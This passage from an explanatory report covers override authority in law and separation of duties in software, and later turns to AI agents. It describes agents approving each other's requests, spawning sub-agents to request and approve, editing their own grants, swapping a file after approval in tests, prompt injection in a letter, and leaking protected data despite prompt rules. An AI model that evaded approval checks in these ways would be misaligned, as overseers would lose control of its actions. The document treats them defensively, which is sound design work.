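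Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact on people. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments determine the level by completing a questionnaire when they design the system, which also covers whether staff can override it and whether the department logs the overrides.

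California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. It sets no minimum time for reading a file. An insurer's software must take the individual patient into account and may not rely solely on data about a group. The plaintiffs say nH Predict did something close to relying solely on group data. The law would probably not have helped Lokken even in California, because federal rules largely displace state law for Medicare Advantage.

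#### Platform workers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, comes closest to covering all five parts of override authority. It applies to companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, and to give them the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects those employees from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. The override provisions of the other laws contain no such protection. If the allegations about naviHealth are true, its staff lacked this protection.

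Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 gives workers an explanation, a contact person and the right to ask for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. The contact person must also have competence, training and authority, but Article 11 doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. A platform must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, so the correction can be due before the reply. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March.

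If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions. If appropriate, this includes changing the system or no longer using it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Court of Justice can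 fine late states, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. A directive binds private companies only once it is written into national law, so for now drivers in most of the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

#### Content moderation and high-risk AI

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to an online platform that has removed their post or suspended their account. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from deciding them solely by automated means. Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, argues that the wording leaves room for staff to supervise at a higher level instead of reading every complaint. A platform could let software answer 100,000 complaints a month while a few employees check samples and adjust the settings.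 That would be much cheaper, but for most users, software would decide the complaint as well as the original case. The employees would control the software's rules but would rarely overrule it on an individual post.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and public benefits, to build them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. Those people must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

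Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the two-key principle that Saltzer and Schroeder described, though two people who look at the same blurred image can easily make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the rule if legislators consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

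The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In June 2026 the Council approved an amendment to the Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date covers uses such as biometrics, credit and benefits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products.

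### Who hears the challenge

A person who contests a decision usually wants someone new to review it, but none of these laws guarantees a new reviewer within the organisation that made the decision.

| Law | Who hears a challenge | Is the first decider excluded? | Where the person can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Someone acting for the organisation | No | Data protection authority or court |
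| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone acting for the organisation | No | Data protection regulator or court |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The platform, under qualified staff | No | Certified dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform, or court |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The article creates no challenge procedure | Does not arise | Other laws apply |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | No | Impartial dispute resolution |
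| Canada's directive | Depends on the government programme | The directive doesn't specify | Depends on the programme |
| California's SB 1120 | The insurer, under existing appeal rules | SB 1120 doesn't specify | Independent medical review, which binds the insurer |

Legislators could have barred the person who made the first decision from reviewing it. The federal rules for Medicare Advantage, for example, require insurers to assign an appeal to someone who took no part in the original denial. If the insurer denied care as medically unnecessary, that person must be a physician with relevant expertise. Some of the successful appeals cited in the naviHealth complaint were made under these rules, so the few patients who appealed could get an independent review.

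Letting the first decider look again has some merit, because that person knows the file and can correct an obvious mistake in minutes when a driver sends in a missing document. But someone who has already rejected the driver's explanation may defend that rejection. A platform can get most of the benefit by letting the first decider restore the account but requiring a colleague to decide whether to uphold the suspension. This works best when reversing a decision costs little. It is less suitable for loans, because a reversal pays out money and the bank still needs a second officer to guard against a forged letter.

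If software made the first decision, a rule that bars the original decision-maker from reviewing it should also bar another run of the same software, for the same reasons that self-approval is unreliable. The GDPR does this by requiring human intervention. Under the looser reading of the Digital Services Act, a platform could use the same model to handle the complaint as long as staff supervised it.

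### Emergency overrides

Even a quick review can take too long. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital, and the records system refuses to show the patient's allergies because the doctor on duty is not on the patient's care team. Hospitals deal with this through an emergency override, a temporary power to act without prior approval. They often call it "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. American health privacy rules require a procedure for emergency access to electronic records but leave its details to the hospital. A sound procedure has five steps:

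1. The hospital decides in advance who may invoke the override, such as any doctor on duty in the emergency department. The doctor invokes it from a personal account, so the record shows who acted.
2. The doctor states a reason that a stranger could check later. "Unconscious, need allergies before surgery" is useful, while "patient care" would fit every case in the building.
3. The system opens that one patient's record and closes it again automatically after a few hours.
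4. The system immediately alerts someone who did not ask for access, such as the hospital's privacy officer. The doctor cannot switch the alert off.
5. Someone other than the doctor reviews the case within days, checking that there was an emergency and that the doctor opened only what the patient's care required.

An automated system should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because an agent under pressure to finish a task could treat any deadline as one. A rule that requires a human decision can also apply in emergencies. The Platform Work Directive makes no exception for urgent suspensions, so a platform that wants to block a driver at three in the morning after an accusation of assault needs someone on duty with the authority to do it.

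#### Patient records and industrial safety systems

Chemical plants have a similar arrangement with a different balance of risks. A safety system might shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. If a pressure sensor fails, engineers may need to bypass that shutdown for a few hours while they replace the sensor. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems, calls for procedures to control bypasses and for other measures to keep the plant safe during them. For example, an operator might watch a second gauge, with orders to stop the reactor by hand if the pressure gets too high.

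The hospital lets the doctor go ahead alone because a wrong refusal could kill the patient, while a wrong disclosure usually harms only the patient's privacy. The bypass is the more dangerous choice in the plant because it removes a protection against explosions. A plant therefore has good reason to require a supervisor's approval first, even under time pressure, and to shut down if nobody can give it. Such a bypass is strictly a fast approval with a time limit rather than an emergency override.

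Automatic expiry also works differently for record access and safety bypasses. It stops a doctor from reading more of a patient record but can't undo what the doctor has already read, whereas it fully restores the protection that a bypass suspended. If the sensor is still broken when the bypass expires, however, the restored safety system may shut down a healthy reactor. Engineers therefore sometimes prefer an alarm that forces someone to decide, although this makes it easier to leave the bypass in place.

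#### How emergency powers become routine

Staff start using an emergency override for routine work when the normal rules don't let them do their jobs. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital where staff could open records through an exception, and found that they used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a ready-made list, and the log was too large for anyone to audit for misuse.

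A reviewer who needs ten minutes per case and has seven hours a week can check 42 cases. If staff use break-glass access 600 times a week, the reviewer can check only 7% of those uses. Staff will eventually notice that few of their reasons are read and put less effort into writing them, which makes the reviews slower.

In August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had bypassed a safety interlock meant to keep them from adding the pesticide to a vessel before the liquid inside was hot enough. The vessel's heater was too weak to reach that temperature on its own, so operators routinely used the bypass to start the process, which made it less likely that anyone would replace the heater.

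Renewal can have the same effect without anyone breaking a rule. If the engineer who requested an eight-hour bypass can renew it alone, 90 renewals will keep it in place for a month, and the plant will have a standing exception that nobody approved as one. Someone other than the requester should approve each renewal, and the standard for approval should rise each time. Letting one action through is also safer than switching off the whole control, which lets everything else through unchecked too. The company Bashi AI switched off a whole control in this way during an emergency change.

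An organisation can detect when emergency overrides are becoming routine by counting them by reason. If a hospital finds that half of them come from anaesthetists who join an operation at short notice, its ordinary permissions are wrong. Whoever has authority over those permissions should then decide whether to give anaesthetists routine access. Granting it would leave the privacy officer with fewer emergency cases to review and more time for each one.

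## Rules for dividing duties among people and programs

An organisation that has decided who may approve overrides still has to stop those people from approving their own requests. Software can enforce this only if the rule is exact. "The requester and the approver must be different people" could mean that an officer may never hold both jobs, or only that an officer may not request and approve an override for the same applicant. The choice affects how many staff a bank needs and which frauds the rule prevents.

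### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Many organisations manage permissions through role-based access control. A bank, for example, attaches permissions to roles such as requester and approver, then assigns people to those roles. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) catalogues the ways to keep such roles apart.

Static separation bars anyone from holding both the requester and approver roles. If Ann, a loan officer, is a requester, she can never approve an override for anyone. Dynamic separation lets Ann hold both roles but not use them at the same time, so she must log out as a requester before she logs in as an approver. Object-based separation lets her use both roles at any time but not act twice on the same case, so she and her colleague Ben can approve each other's requests. History-based separation also depends on what each person has already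 done in a case, but it bars only the combinations of actions that the bank's policy forbids. Ann could then correct a typing mistake in her own request, which object-based separation would block as a second action.

| Rule | May Ann hold both roles? | May she use both on one day? | Can she approve her own request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No | No, unless she changes roles in between |
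| Dynamic | Yes | Yes, in separate sessions | Yes, in a new session |
| Object-based | Yes | Yes, on different cases | No |
| History-based | Yes | Yes | No, if the policy lists the two steps as conflicting |

The weakness of dynamic separation is easy to exploit. Ann can file a request, log out, log in again as an approver and approve it. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, conclude that the rule doesn't enforce separation of duties at all. Its real use is to limit how much power anyone has at a given moment, which also limits the damage from a mistake. Even so, it is one of only two kinds of constraint in ANSI INCITS 359, the American standard for role-based access control, which dates from 2004. (Some authors also use "dynamic" for rules that apply case by case, so a product that advertises dynamic separation may offer either.)

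History-based separation can also fail if the bank's policy doesn't state which steps conflict. Under Simon and Zurko's definition, no one may perform *all* the actions of a task on the same item. If the task is to request, approve and book a loan, and the lending system books it, Ann could request and approve the same override without breaking that rule.

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on business security described static separation, in which each employee may use only certain programs. In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland objected that offices don't work this way. In a purchasing department, an officer with nothing else to do will enter invoices when the clerks have a backlog, and a supervisor may check a complicated invoice personally. But an officer never verifies an invoice they entered. Nash and Poland therefore proposed the object-based rule, which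 prevents the same person from entering and verifying an invoice but leaves staff free to help each other.

### Cases that carry their own history

A case-by-case rule needs a record of who has done what. On paper this is simple, because a form carries its signatures with it and the next clerk can see them. Databases usually store a record separately from its history. Ravi Sandhu proposed a remedy in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988). Each record carries a list of the steps it must go through and the role that may perform each one. As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles. For an override, the list would develop like this:

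| Step | At the start | After the request | After the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Loan officer | Ann | Ann |
| Approve | Loan officer | Loan officer | Ben |
| Audit | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor |

Ann's role as a loan officer would allow her to take the second step, but the software blocks her because her name is already on the list. The list also enforces the order of the steps, since nobody can approve a request that doesn't exist yet.

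Nash and Poland describe a similar label and add that the software can mark a step as not yet done if someone later changes the data in a way that invalidates it. For example, if Ann raises the loan from $12,000 to $15,000 after Ben has approved it, his name disappears from the list and he has to decide again.

This works for an override because the case has only a few steps. A borrower's account may have hundreds of entries over the years, and a bank would not have enough clerks to use a different one for each. Sandhu's *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) solves this by letting an account change only as a side effect of a step in some short-lived case, such as a payment voucher, and applying the separation to that case. A bank could protect its cut-off score in the same way, allowing a change from 660 to 640 only after a rule-change request has gone through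 its own steps.

The history of one record can also restrict who may act on another. In Sandhu's example, a supervisor who created an account should not approve payments from it, even though each payment is a separate record that the supervisor has not handled.

### When excluding roles is not enough

Static exclusion remains the basic tool in practice because software can check it without looking at individual cases. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, the documentation for the identity-management program midPoint, says the program currently offers role exclusion and leaves more complex rules for later. An administrator can set midPoint to block a conflicting role or require an extra approval before assigning it.

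ANSI INCITS 359 has a general form of this rule. For a set of roles *R* and a number *n*, no user may hold *n* or more of the roles in *R*:

*number of roles in R that user u holds < n, for every user u*

Suppose *R* contains the requester, approver and auditor roles. With *n* = 2, nobody may hold two of them, so a case that uses all three needs three people. With *n* = 3, the rule only stops someone from holding all three. Ann may then be both requester and approver, and a bank that relies on this rule alone will let her approve her own requests.

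Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of rule, a role constraint that limits what one person may hold, from the goal it is supposed to serve. The goal is that a sensitive task should need at least *k* people, meaning that no group of *k* − 1 people should together hold all the permissions the task requires. One can be met without the other.

Suppose the bank wants three people involved in every override. It bars anyone from being both requester and approver, or both approver and auditor, but forgets to bar anyone from being both requester and auditor. Ann becomes requester and auditor, and Ben becomes approver. This breaks no rule, but two people can now complete the process, and Ann audits her own requests.

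Adding the missing exclusion fixes this, but later changes to roles or their permissions can undo the fix. If the bank creates a branch manager role for its small offices, with permission both to request and to approve, none of the three exclusions covers it. A branch manager can then approve their own requests without holding two excluded roles. Li and colleagues warn that exclusions that were adequate when written may become inadequate when permissions move between roles.

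#### How hard it is to check

The bank could use a computer to check whether its exclusions guarantee the number of people it wants. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete, even in the simplest version, where every exclusion covers two roles and the bank only wants to confirm that no single person can do everything. This means a counterexample is easy to verify once found, but no known method can always find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time as the number of roles grows.

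Their proof turns a logic puzzle known to be hard into a question about roles. Each true-or-false statement in the puzzle becomes a role that a person may or may not hold. An exclusion between two roles means that the two statements cannot both be true, and a permission that comes with any of three roles means that at least one of three statements must be true. A set of roles that gives one person every permission without including an excluded pair solves the puzzle. With 30 roles, one person could hold any of about a billion combinations.

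The hard question covers every way the bank might ever assign its staff, but the bank can usually check whether its present staff could evade the goal. That check is also coNP-complete in general, but the work grows quickly only with *k*, which is usually small. A bank with 200 employees that wants at least three people involved has to check 19,900 pairs, and if it wants four, about 1.3 million groups of three. A computer can easily do that whenever someone changes a role or a permission. Li and colleagues also note that good programs exist for the kind of logic problem that the harder question reduces to.

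*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan and Ray, 2025) proves under mild assumptions that checking safety is also coNP-complete in next-generation access control, a more recent model in which permissions depend on attributes of users and data. The paper's algorithm does far better than brute force under some realistic conditions, but realistic examples with mutually exclusive attributes bring it close to its worst case.

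#### Changing jobs

A check of who holds which permissions can also miss a violation that unfolds over time. Suppose Ann files a request on Monday, gives up the requester role that evening and becomes an approver on Tuesday. She then approves Monday's request. She never held both roles at once, so a static check passes on both days. Li and colleagues suggest that the bank either clear all open cases before revoking someone's permission, or keep a history for those cases. Sandhu's list would catch Ann because her name stays on the request.

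Chadwick, Xu and colleagues point out in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* that static rules also depend on one system having a record of everyone's roles. If an outside broker files requests with the bank and keeps its own staff list, the bank's software may have no record that one of the bank's approvers also works for the broker.

### Whether enough people remain

A strict rule can make a process impossible to finish. The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether every step can be assigned to an eligible person without breaking the rules on which steps different people must perform. Li and colleagues mention earlier research that called this problem "consistency checking".

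An override has four steps: request, approval, execution and audit. If a different person must perform each step, a branch with only Ann, Ben and Cara cannot complete an override. If only the requester, approver and auditor must differ, three people are enough. Ann can request the loan and book it, Ben can approve it and Cara can audit it. Ann can safely book the loan if the software accepts only the exact loan that Ben approved.

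The three still have no backup. If Ben is ill, Ann and Cara cannot fill three separate roles, so the applicant has to wait. Cara's absence is less urgent because the bank can pay out the loan and audit it when she returns, though the case remains unfinished until then.

The branch needs at least four people to keep working when any one of them is away, and the fourth must be able to do the right duties. If Dev joins but may only file requests, the branch still stops whenever Ben is away. It can keep working through any single absence if Ann may request or approve, Ben may approve or audit, Cara may audit or request, and Dev may do any of the three.

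That arrangement requires a case-by-case rule because everyone holds at least two roles. Under static separation, each person would have only one role and each role would need a deputy, so this branch would need six people and have to pay two extra salaries.

Even with enough people, a task can stall if someone performs an early step and is then barred from a later one that only they could do. Suppose Ben is the only approver in the building and files a request because Ann is at lunch. He can no longer approve it, since he filed it. Before accepting his request, software could check whether someone would still be able to perform the remaining steps, and warn him if not.

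Sandhu discusses three ways to resolve this once it has happened, and considers all of them useful. The bank can cancel the case and start again, have Ann redo the request under her own name, or keep Ben's request and change the name on it to Ann's. Changing the name is the quickest but least reliable option, because Ann takes responsibility for a request she may not have read, in which case Ben has in effect approved his own request.

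Nash and Poland give a practical reason for providing such a route. Only one authorised person may be present at times, for example during lunch breaks. If the rules then stop the work, staff will break them, for instance by borrowing passwords, which is worse than openly allowing an exception.

#### Reserves and collusion

Having more eligible people also gives a dishonest requester more approvers to choose from. Nash and Poland describe a device that addressed both problems, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, which banks used to authorise payment messages. It recognised up to twelve authorising officers in two teams, Green and Yellow, and every payment needed an officer from each. Each day a manager activated one or two officers per team. With two active in each, payments could continue if one officer from either team was absent. With six officers in each team, there were 36 possible pairs, but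 at most four pairs could authorise a payment on a given day.

According to Simon and Zurko, Clark and Wilson had suggested choosing people at random, so that two conspirators could work together only by luck. Software can easily make random choices, and doing so prevents requesters from picking a friendly approver.

### Programs and agents as parties

Sandhu argued in 1990 that when programs make the decisions, three separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a payment, and no one programmer should be able to modify all three. Sandhu rejected the view that a single program could do all three steps as long as its programmer did not also operate it, because that programmer could write both a fraudulent payment and its approval. Under the same rule, whoever maintains a bank's scoring system should not also maintain the program that approves overrides of its decisions.

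AI agents make it harder to count the parties because they can start other agents. A loan officer's agent might start one agent to write an override request and another to approve it. Each could have its own account, so a rule that compares accounts would not stop them. Simon and Zurko addressed a simpler version of this problem, in which one person has several accounts. They grouped each person's accounts and applied the rule to the group, since duties must be separated "between users, not just principals". Similarly, an agent should count as one party with every agent it starts and with the person who instructs it.

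If Ann, Ben and Cara run ten agents each, the branch can process far more requests, but it still has only three parties to divide duties among. An automated approver counts as a fourth only if someone else, such as the bank's security department, installs and controls it.

#### Limits on delegation

Agents also need rules about which permissions they may pass on. The clearest working example is L3M, a system built mainly at Amazon for running agents. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent holds a grant, a record of what it may do, such as which files it may change and which websites it may contact. A person issues the first grant. When an agent starts another, it requests a grant for the new agent, and L3M refuses the request if any part of it exceeds the parent agent's grant.

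L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the running code follows these rules. No agent can issue a grant to itself. A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, except for access to the parent's own branches and mail. However long the chain of agents becomes, the last agent's access never exceeds the grant that the person gave the first, except for the branch and mail access added along the way.

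If a child can never have more authority than its parent, then a parent that can start both a requester and an approver must itself have the power to request and to approve. It keeps both powers even when it splits them between two children, which is the strongest reason for counting all three as one party. A real approver therefore has to receive its authority from a different person, through a different chain.

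Splitting powers among an agent's children still helps against deception from outside. Suppose the creditor's letter contains a prompt injection. Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern in which a program would give the letter to a new agent with an empty grant and ask whether the letter admits a mistake. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes on the answer. A forged letter would still get a false "yes", and hidden instructions could change the answer, but neither could otherwise influence the agent with real authority.

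Some powers also need a limit on their combined use. Suppose Ann may approve up to $15,000 of overrides a day and gives ten agents the same limit. None of them exceeds her authority, but together they could approve $150,000 a day. L3M avoids this problem with an agent's budget of model calls by lending the budget instead of copying it. An agent with 100 calls that lends 60 to one child and 30 to another has 10 left, so L3M refuses a request for 20 more. A bank could treat Ann's $15,000 the same way.

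The proofs have limits. The bound on the whole chain does not cover cases where a person later gives an agent more authority than its parent has. When an agent higher up issues a new grant, L3M compares it with the issuer's authority, not with that of every agent in between. The budget proof covers only one round of lending at a time. L3M also has a permission called "wild", which includes unrestricted use of the command line. An agent that holds it could edit its own grant with one command, and the only safeguard is a review of that command.

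These restrictions reduce the share of tasks a model solves. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. In L3M with a command line and no review, the model solved 41.7% of them. When they removed the command line and left only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%. It solved 59.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code with all permission checks off, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute that gap to L3M's lack of tuning.

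#### Agents that approve for one another

L3M also uses a reviewing model, which can't call tools, to judge risky actions. Eisenach and colleagues present this as separation of duties, since one model proposes the action and another judges it. By default, the reviewer is a smaller model, or the agent's own model if no smaller one is available. Using the same model for both roles still separates the duties, but the two copies may share blind spots. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the grants as a security boundary, not on the review.

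Agents can get around even an object-based rule by approving each other's requests, a danger that Jing raises. Suppose Ann's agent files a request and Ben's approves it, and then they switch roles for the next case. The requester and approver are different agents in each case, so the rule accepts every approval, even if neither agent has evaluated the requests.

People could also trade approvals, but Simon and Zurko point out that conspiring raises the risk of getting caught. Two agents with the same instructions may trade approvals without planning to.

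Static separation is a better choice for agents than for people. An agent that approves overrides should never file them, so that agents cannot trade approvals. Nash and Poland's main objection, that staff have to cover for one another, has little force here because a bank can start another copy of an approving agent in seconds. The requesting agent should not be able to choose its approver, and the approving agent should answer to someone who has no stake in the request.

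Limiting how agents communicate also helps. In L3M, an agent can by default message only the agents above and below it in its own chain. Two agents with the same parent therefore cannot arrange approvals by mail unless a grant lets them write to each other. They might still leave notes in a file that both can open, so a bank that wants independent approvers has to close that route too.

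## Enforcing approval in software

A rule that Ann may not approve her own override has no effect until a program blocks the loan from being booked without Ben's approval. This program, called the enforcement point, checks for a valid approval and can stop a change from taking effect. For this loan, it belongs in the lending system, directly before the step that pays out the $12,000.

### One override, step by step

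Ann fills in a request for the applicant with 648 points and attaches the creditor's letter. The software copies the request into a record with a fixed format, in which each field has a set place and can be written in only one way. The format is fixed because a program treats "12,000" and "12000.00" as different strings, even though Ben reads them as the same amount, and because an amount without a currency could be in dollars or pesos. The record also names Ann, the application, and the version of the lending policy in force, so an auditor can later see which rules applied.

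The software then computes the record's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Common hash functions such as SHA-256 are designed to make it infeasible to construct another record with the same hash. The record also contains the letter's hash, so nobody can swap the letter without changing the record's hash.

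Ben logs in, reads the record and approves it. An approval service then issues an approval credential containing the record's hash, Ben's name, an expiry time and a single-use serial number. The service signs the credential with a secret key, so no other program can produce a valid one. The lending system, as executor, checks the record and the credential, then books the loan.

In the pseudocode below, `require` means "refuse unless the software can establish that this is true".

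```
request(user, change, evidence):
    record = fixed_form(change, hash(evidence), user, policy_version)
    store record under hash(record)

approve(user, h):
    record = load(h)
    require user has just proved their identity
    require user may approve this kind of change
    require person_behind(user) is neither the requester nor the beneficiary
    return sign(h, user, expiry = now + 24 hours, new serial number)

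execute(record, credential):
    require the signature is valid
    require hash(record) = credential.h
    require now < credential.expiry
    require the approver still has authority
    in one indivisible step:
        require the serial number is unused, and mark it used
        do exactly what the record says
        log the result

on any error or timeout: refuse
```

| Check | Failure it prevents |
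|---|---|
| Fixed form | Two programs read one request differently |
| Recent proof of identity | Somebody uses a session that Ben left open |
| Power to approve | A colleague without override authority approves the loan |
| Different person | Ann approves her own request from a second account |
| Signature | A program or an agent writes its own approval |
| Matching hash | Somebody raises the loan to $15,000 after Ben has approved $12,000 |
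| Expiry | Somebody uses the approval months later, when the applicant has lost their job |
| Authority at execution | The bank acts on the approval of an officer it has since dismissed |
| Single use | The bank pays out the same loan twice |
| Refusal on error | The bank pays because the approval service was down |

Checking the serial number and marking it as used must be one indivisible step, because two copies of the executor might receive the same credential at the same moment. If each checks the number first and marks it later, both can find it unused and both will pay. A database prevents this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the money leaves through another company's payment system, the payment can't be part of the transaction, so the executor has to mark the credential as used before it sends the payment. If it crashes between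 the two steps, someone has to find out whether the money went out, but no one is paid twice.

Jing's system puts four roles between an AI agent and the operating system. Jing added two of its checks only after tests showed that approvals failed without them. An early version checked only a hash of the agent's stated intention, not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then replace the file. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Once the executor hashed the file itself, none of the seven ran. Another version accepted the same approval more than once and blocked only 77.8% of the test cases for reused approvals. Making approvals single-use raised the figure to 100%.

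Checking authority at the moment of execution adds a delay that developers may be tempted to avoid. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measured this delay, and the effects of reducing it, in software that companies use to exchange data under contract. A fresh check added about 20 milliseconds to each action, or about a second over a plan of 50 steps. Reusing each answer for five seconds removed nearly all of the delay but let through 99 further actions after the researchers had revoked permission. A third version, which read the contract but not the separate register of revocations, was still allowing actions when the test ended after 30 seconds. A bank that books a few hundred overrides a day has no reason to avoid a 20-millisecond delay on each one.

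A matching hash proves that the bank carried out what Ben approved, but not that Ben understood it. If the screen shows $12,000 while the stored record contains $120,000, Ben's approval covers the larger loan. Lee and Lee warn that what a reviewer sees can differ from what the software reads, and that tying an approval to a hash doesn't prevent this. The software should therefore generate the display from the stored record and show every field that affects the outcome.

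### Refusing by default

An executor that refuses on error must distinguish a lookup that failed from one that worked and found nothing, as Song (2026) does in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*. If the executor checks whether the bank has withdrawn Ben's authority and the staff database doesn't respond, failing to find a withdrawal is not evidence that Ben still has authority. Song illustrates the distinction with a system that publishes product reviews, in which a review waits for a person when the policy service is unavailable. Song did not test this example against a real model.

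Jing deliberately broke something the system depended on, such as the policy file or the log, in 32 test cases. The system refused to act in 28 of them (87.5%) but failed to refuse in the other four. Developers can easily miss a few of the ways software breaks, even when they design it to refuse by default.

If Ben never answers, the software should close the request as refused, as it would after a fault. Otherwise Ann could get approval by sending the request on a day when Ben is away. The software should not record the refusal as Ben's decision.

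The software refuses a change by default until someone approves it, and the effect on the applicant depends on the change. If a benefits office needs approval to suspend a payment, the applicant keeps receiving money in the meantime. But an applicant whose payment was stopped by mistake goes without money until someone approves restoring it, so the office needs a deadline and a second approver who takes over when the first is absent. For emergencies, NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, the catalogue that also contains the separation-of-duties control AC-5, describes an audited override of access controls. The organisation decides in advance which roles may use it and under which conditions.

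### Where the check belongs

The loan software can hide the Approve button when Ann opens her own request. This helps her see at once that she needs a colleague's approval, but it doesn't stop her from approving the request herself. The button sends a message to a server, and Ann can send the same message without the button. AI agents often call the server directly, without loading the screen.

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, give a clean statement of the rule. ContextNest manages documents that AI agents rely on, such as a company's purchasing policy, and agents receive only the published ones. Proposition 2 of the paper concerns any version *v* of a document with author *α(v)*. Whoever changes its status from draft to published must satisfy

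*principal ≠ α(v)*

In ContextNest, even someone with full reviewing rights cannot publish a version they wrote. The programming interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, and every screen and agent has to use that interface, so a faulty or malicious screen cannot bypass the rule. This is a description of the design, which the paper does not test, since its experiments concern how agents find documents.

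A program can bypass an approval check in the server if it has another way to reach the data. Suppose a nightly program that corrects addresses can write to the bank's table of loans. Whoever controls that program can book a loan without approval. To prevent this, the bank can give only the executor's account permission to write to the table, or it can put the check in the database, where it applies to every program.

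An instruction in an agent's prompt is a weaker control than a hidden button because it works only if the model follows it. Lee and Lee tested this by giving nine model configurations a trade document with company names that the contract required them to withhold. When only the prompt stated the rule, the models revealed a protected value in 56 of the 219 trials that tried to extract one. A small open model produced 47 of the 56, and three configurations revealed none. When a separate program removed the protected fields before the document reached the model, no model revealed a protected value.

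In a related set of 895 trials, 27 of the 52 leaks came in refusals, because the model quoted the protected value while declining the request. Enforcement outside the model also has a gap. The program removed only the fields that the contract named, so it let the protected value through in all seven further test cases where the value appeared elsewhere, for instance in a free-text remark. An approval check has the same limitation, since it applies only to operations that somebody has listed as needing approval.

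### Why two different accounts are not enough

Checking that different accounts requested and approved a loan does not prove that two people took part. Even if two people did, the approver may have a stake in the loan.

Suppose Ann files a request for a loan to Ben, and Ben approves it. The requester and approver have different accounts, but Ben has approved his own loan. SailPoint Community, a forum for users of an identity-management product, describes this problem in companies that let any member of a group approve access requests, because the person who will receive the access may belong to the group. It suggests a short script that blocks that member and lets the others approve. According to Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester*, Oracle's software stops people from approving any request they submit, whether for themselves or for someone else.

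An administrator of the login system who can reset Ben's password can log in as Ben, and the record will show two accounts and two names even though one person acted. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, changed its approval service in February to prevent this (AWS 2026). The service now emails a six-digit code to the approver's registered address, and the approver has to enter it within ten minutes. This works only if the administrator can't read or redirect Ben's email. A physical security key would work without email, as long as the administrator can't register a new key in Ben's name.

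An AI agent can act through a person's real account without anyone having stolen it. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for running scientific computations in which every process, including agents, runs under the user's own identity and access token. The computing centre can therefore trace each action to a responsible user and limit it to what that user may do. But if Ben's agent can use Ben's open session, it can approve as Ben. Proof of identity at approval should therefore require something the agent cannot reach, such as a code on Ben's phone.

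### Dual authorization in practice

NIST's control AC-3(2), called dual authorization or two-person control, requires two authorised people to approve the most sensitive commands before they run. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the opportunity for collusion, and to weigh the risk of using the control where public safety needs an immediate response. Organisations choose which commands the control covers, and NIST doesn't specify how the software should work.

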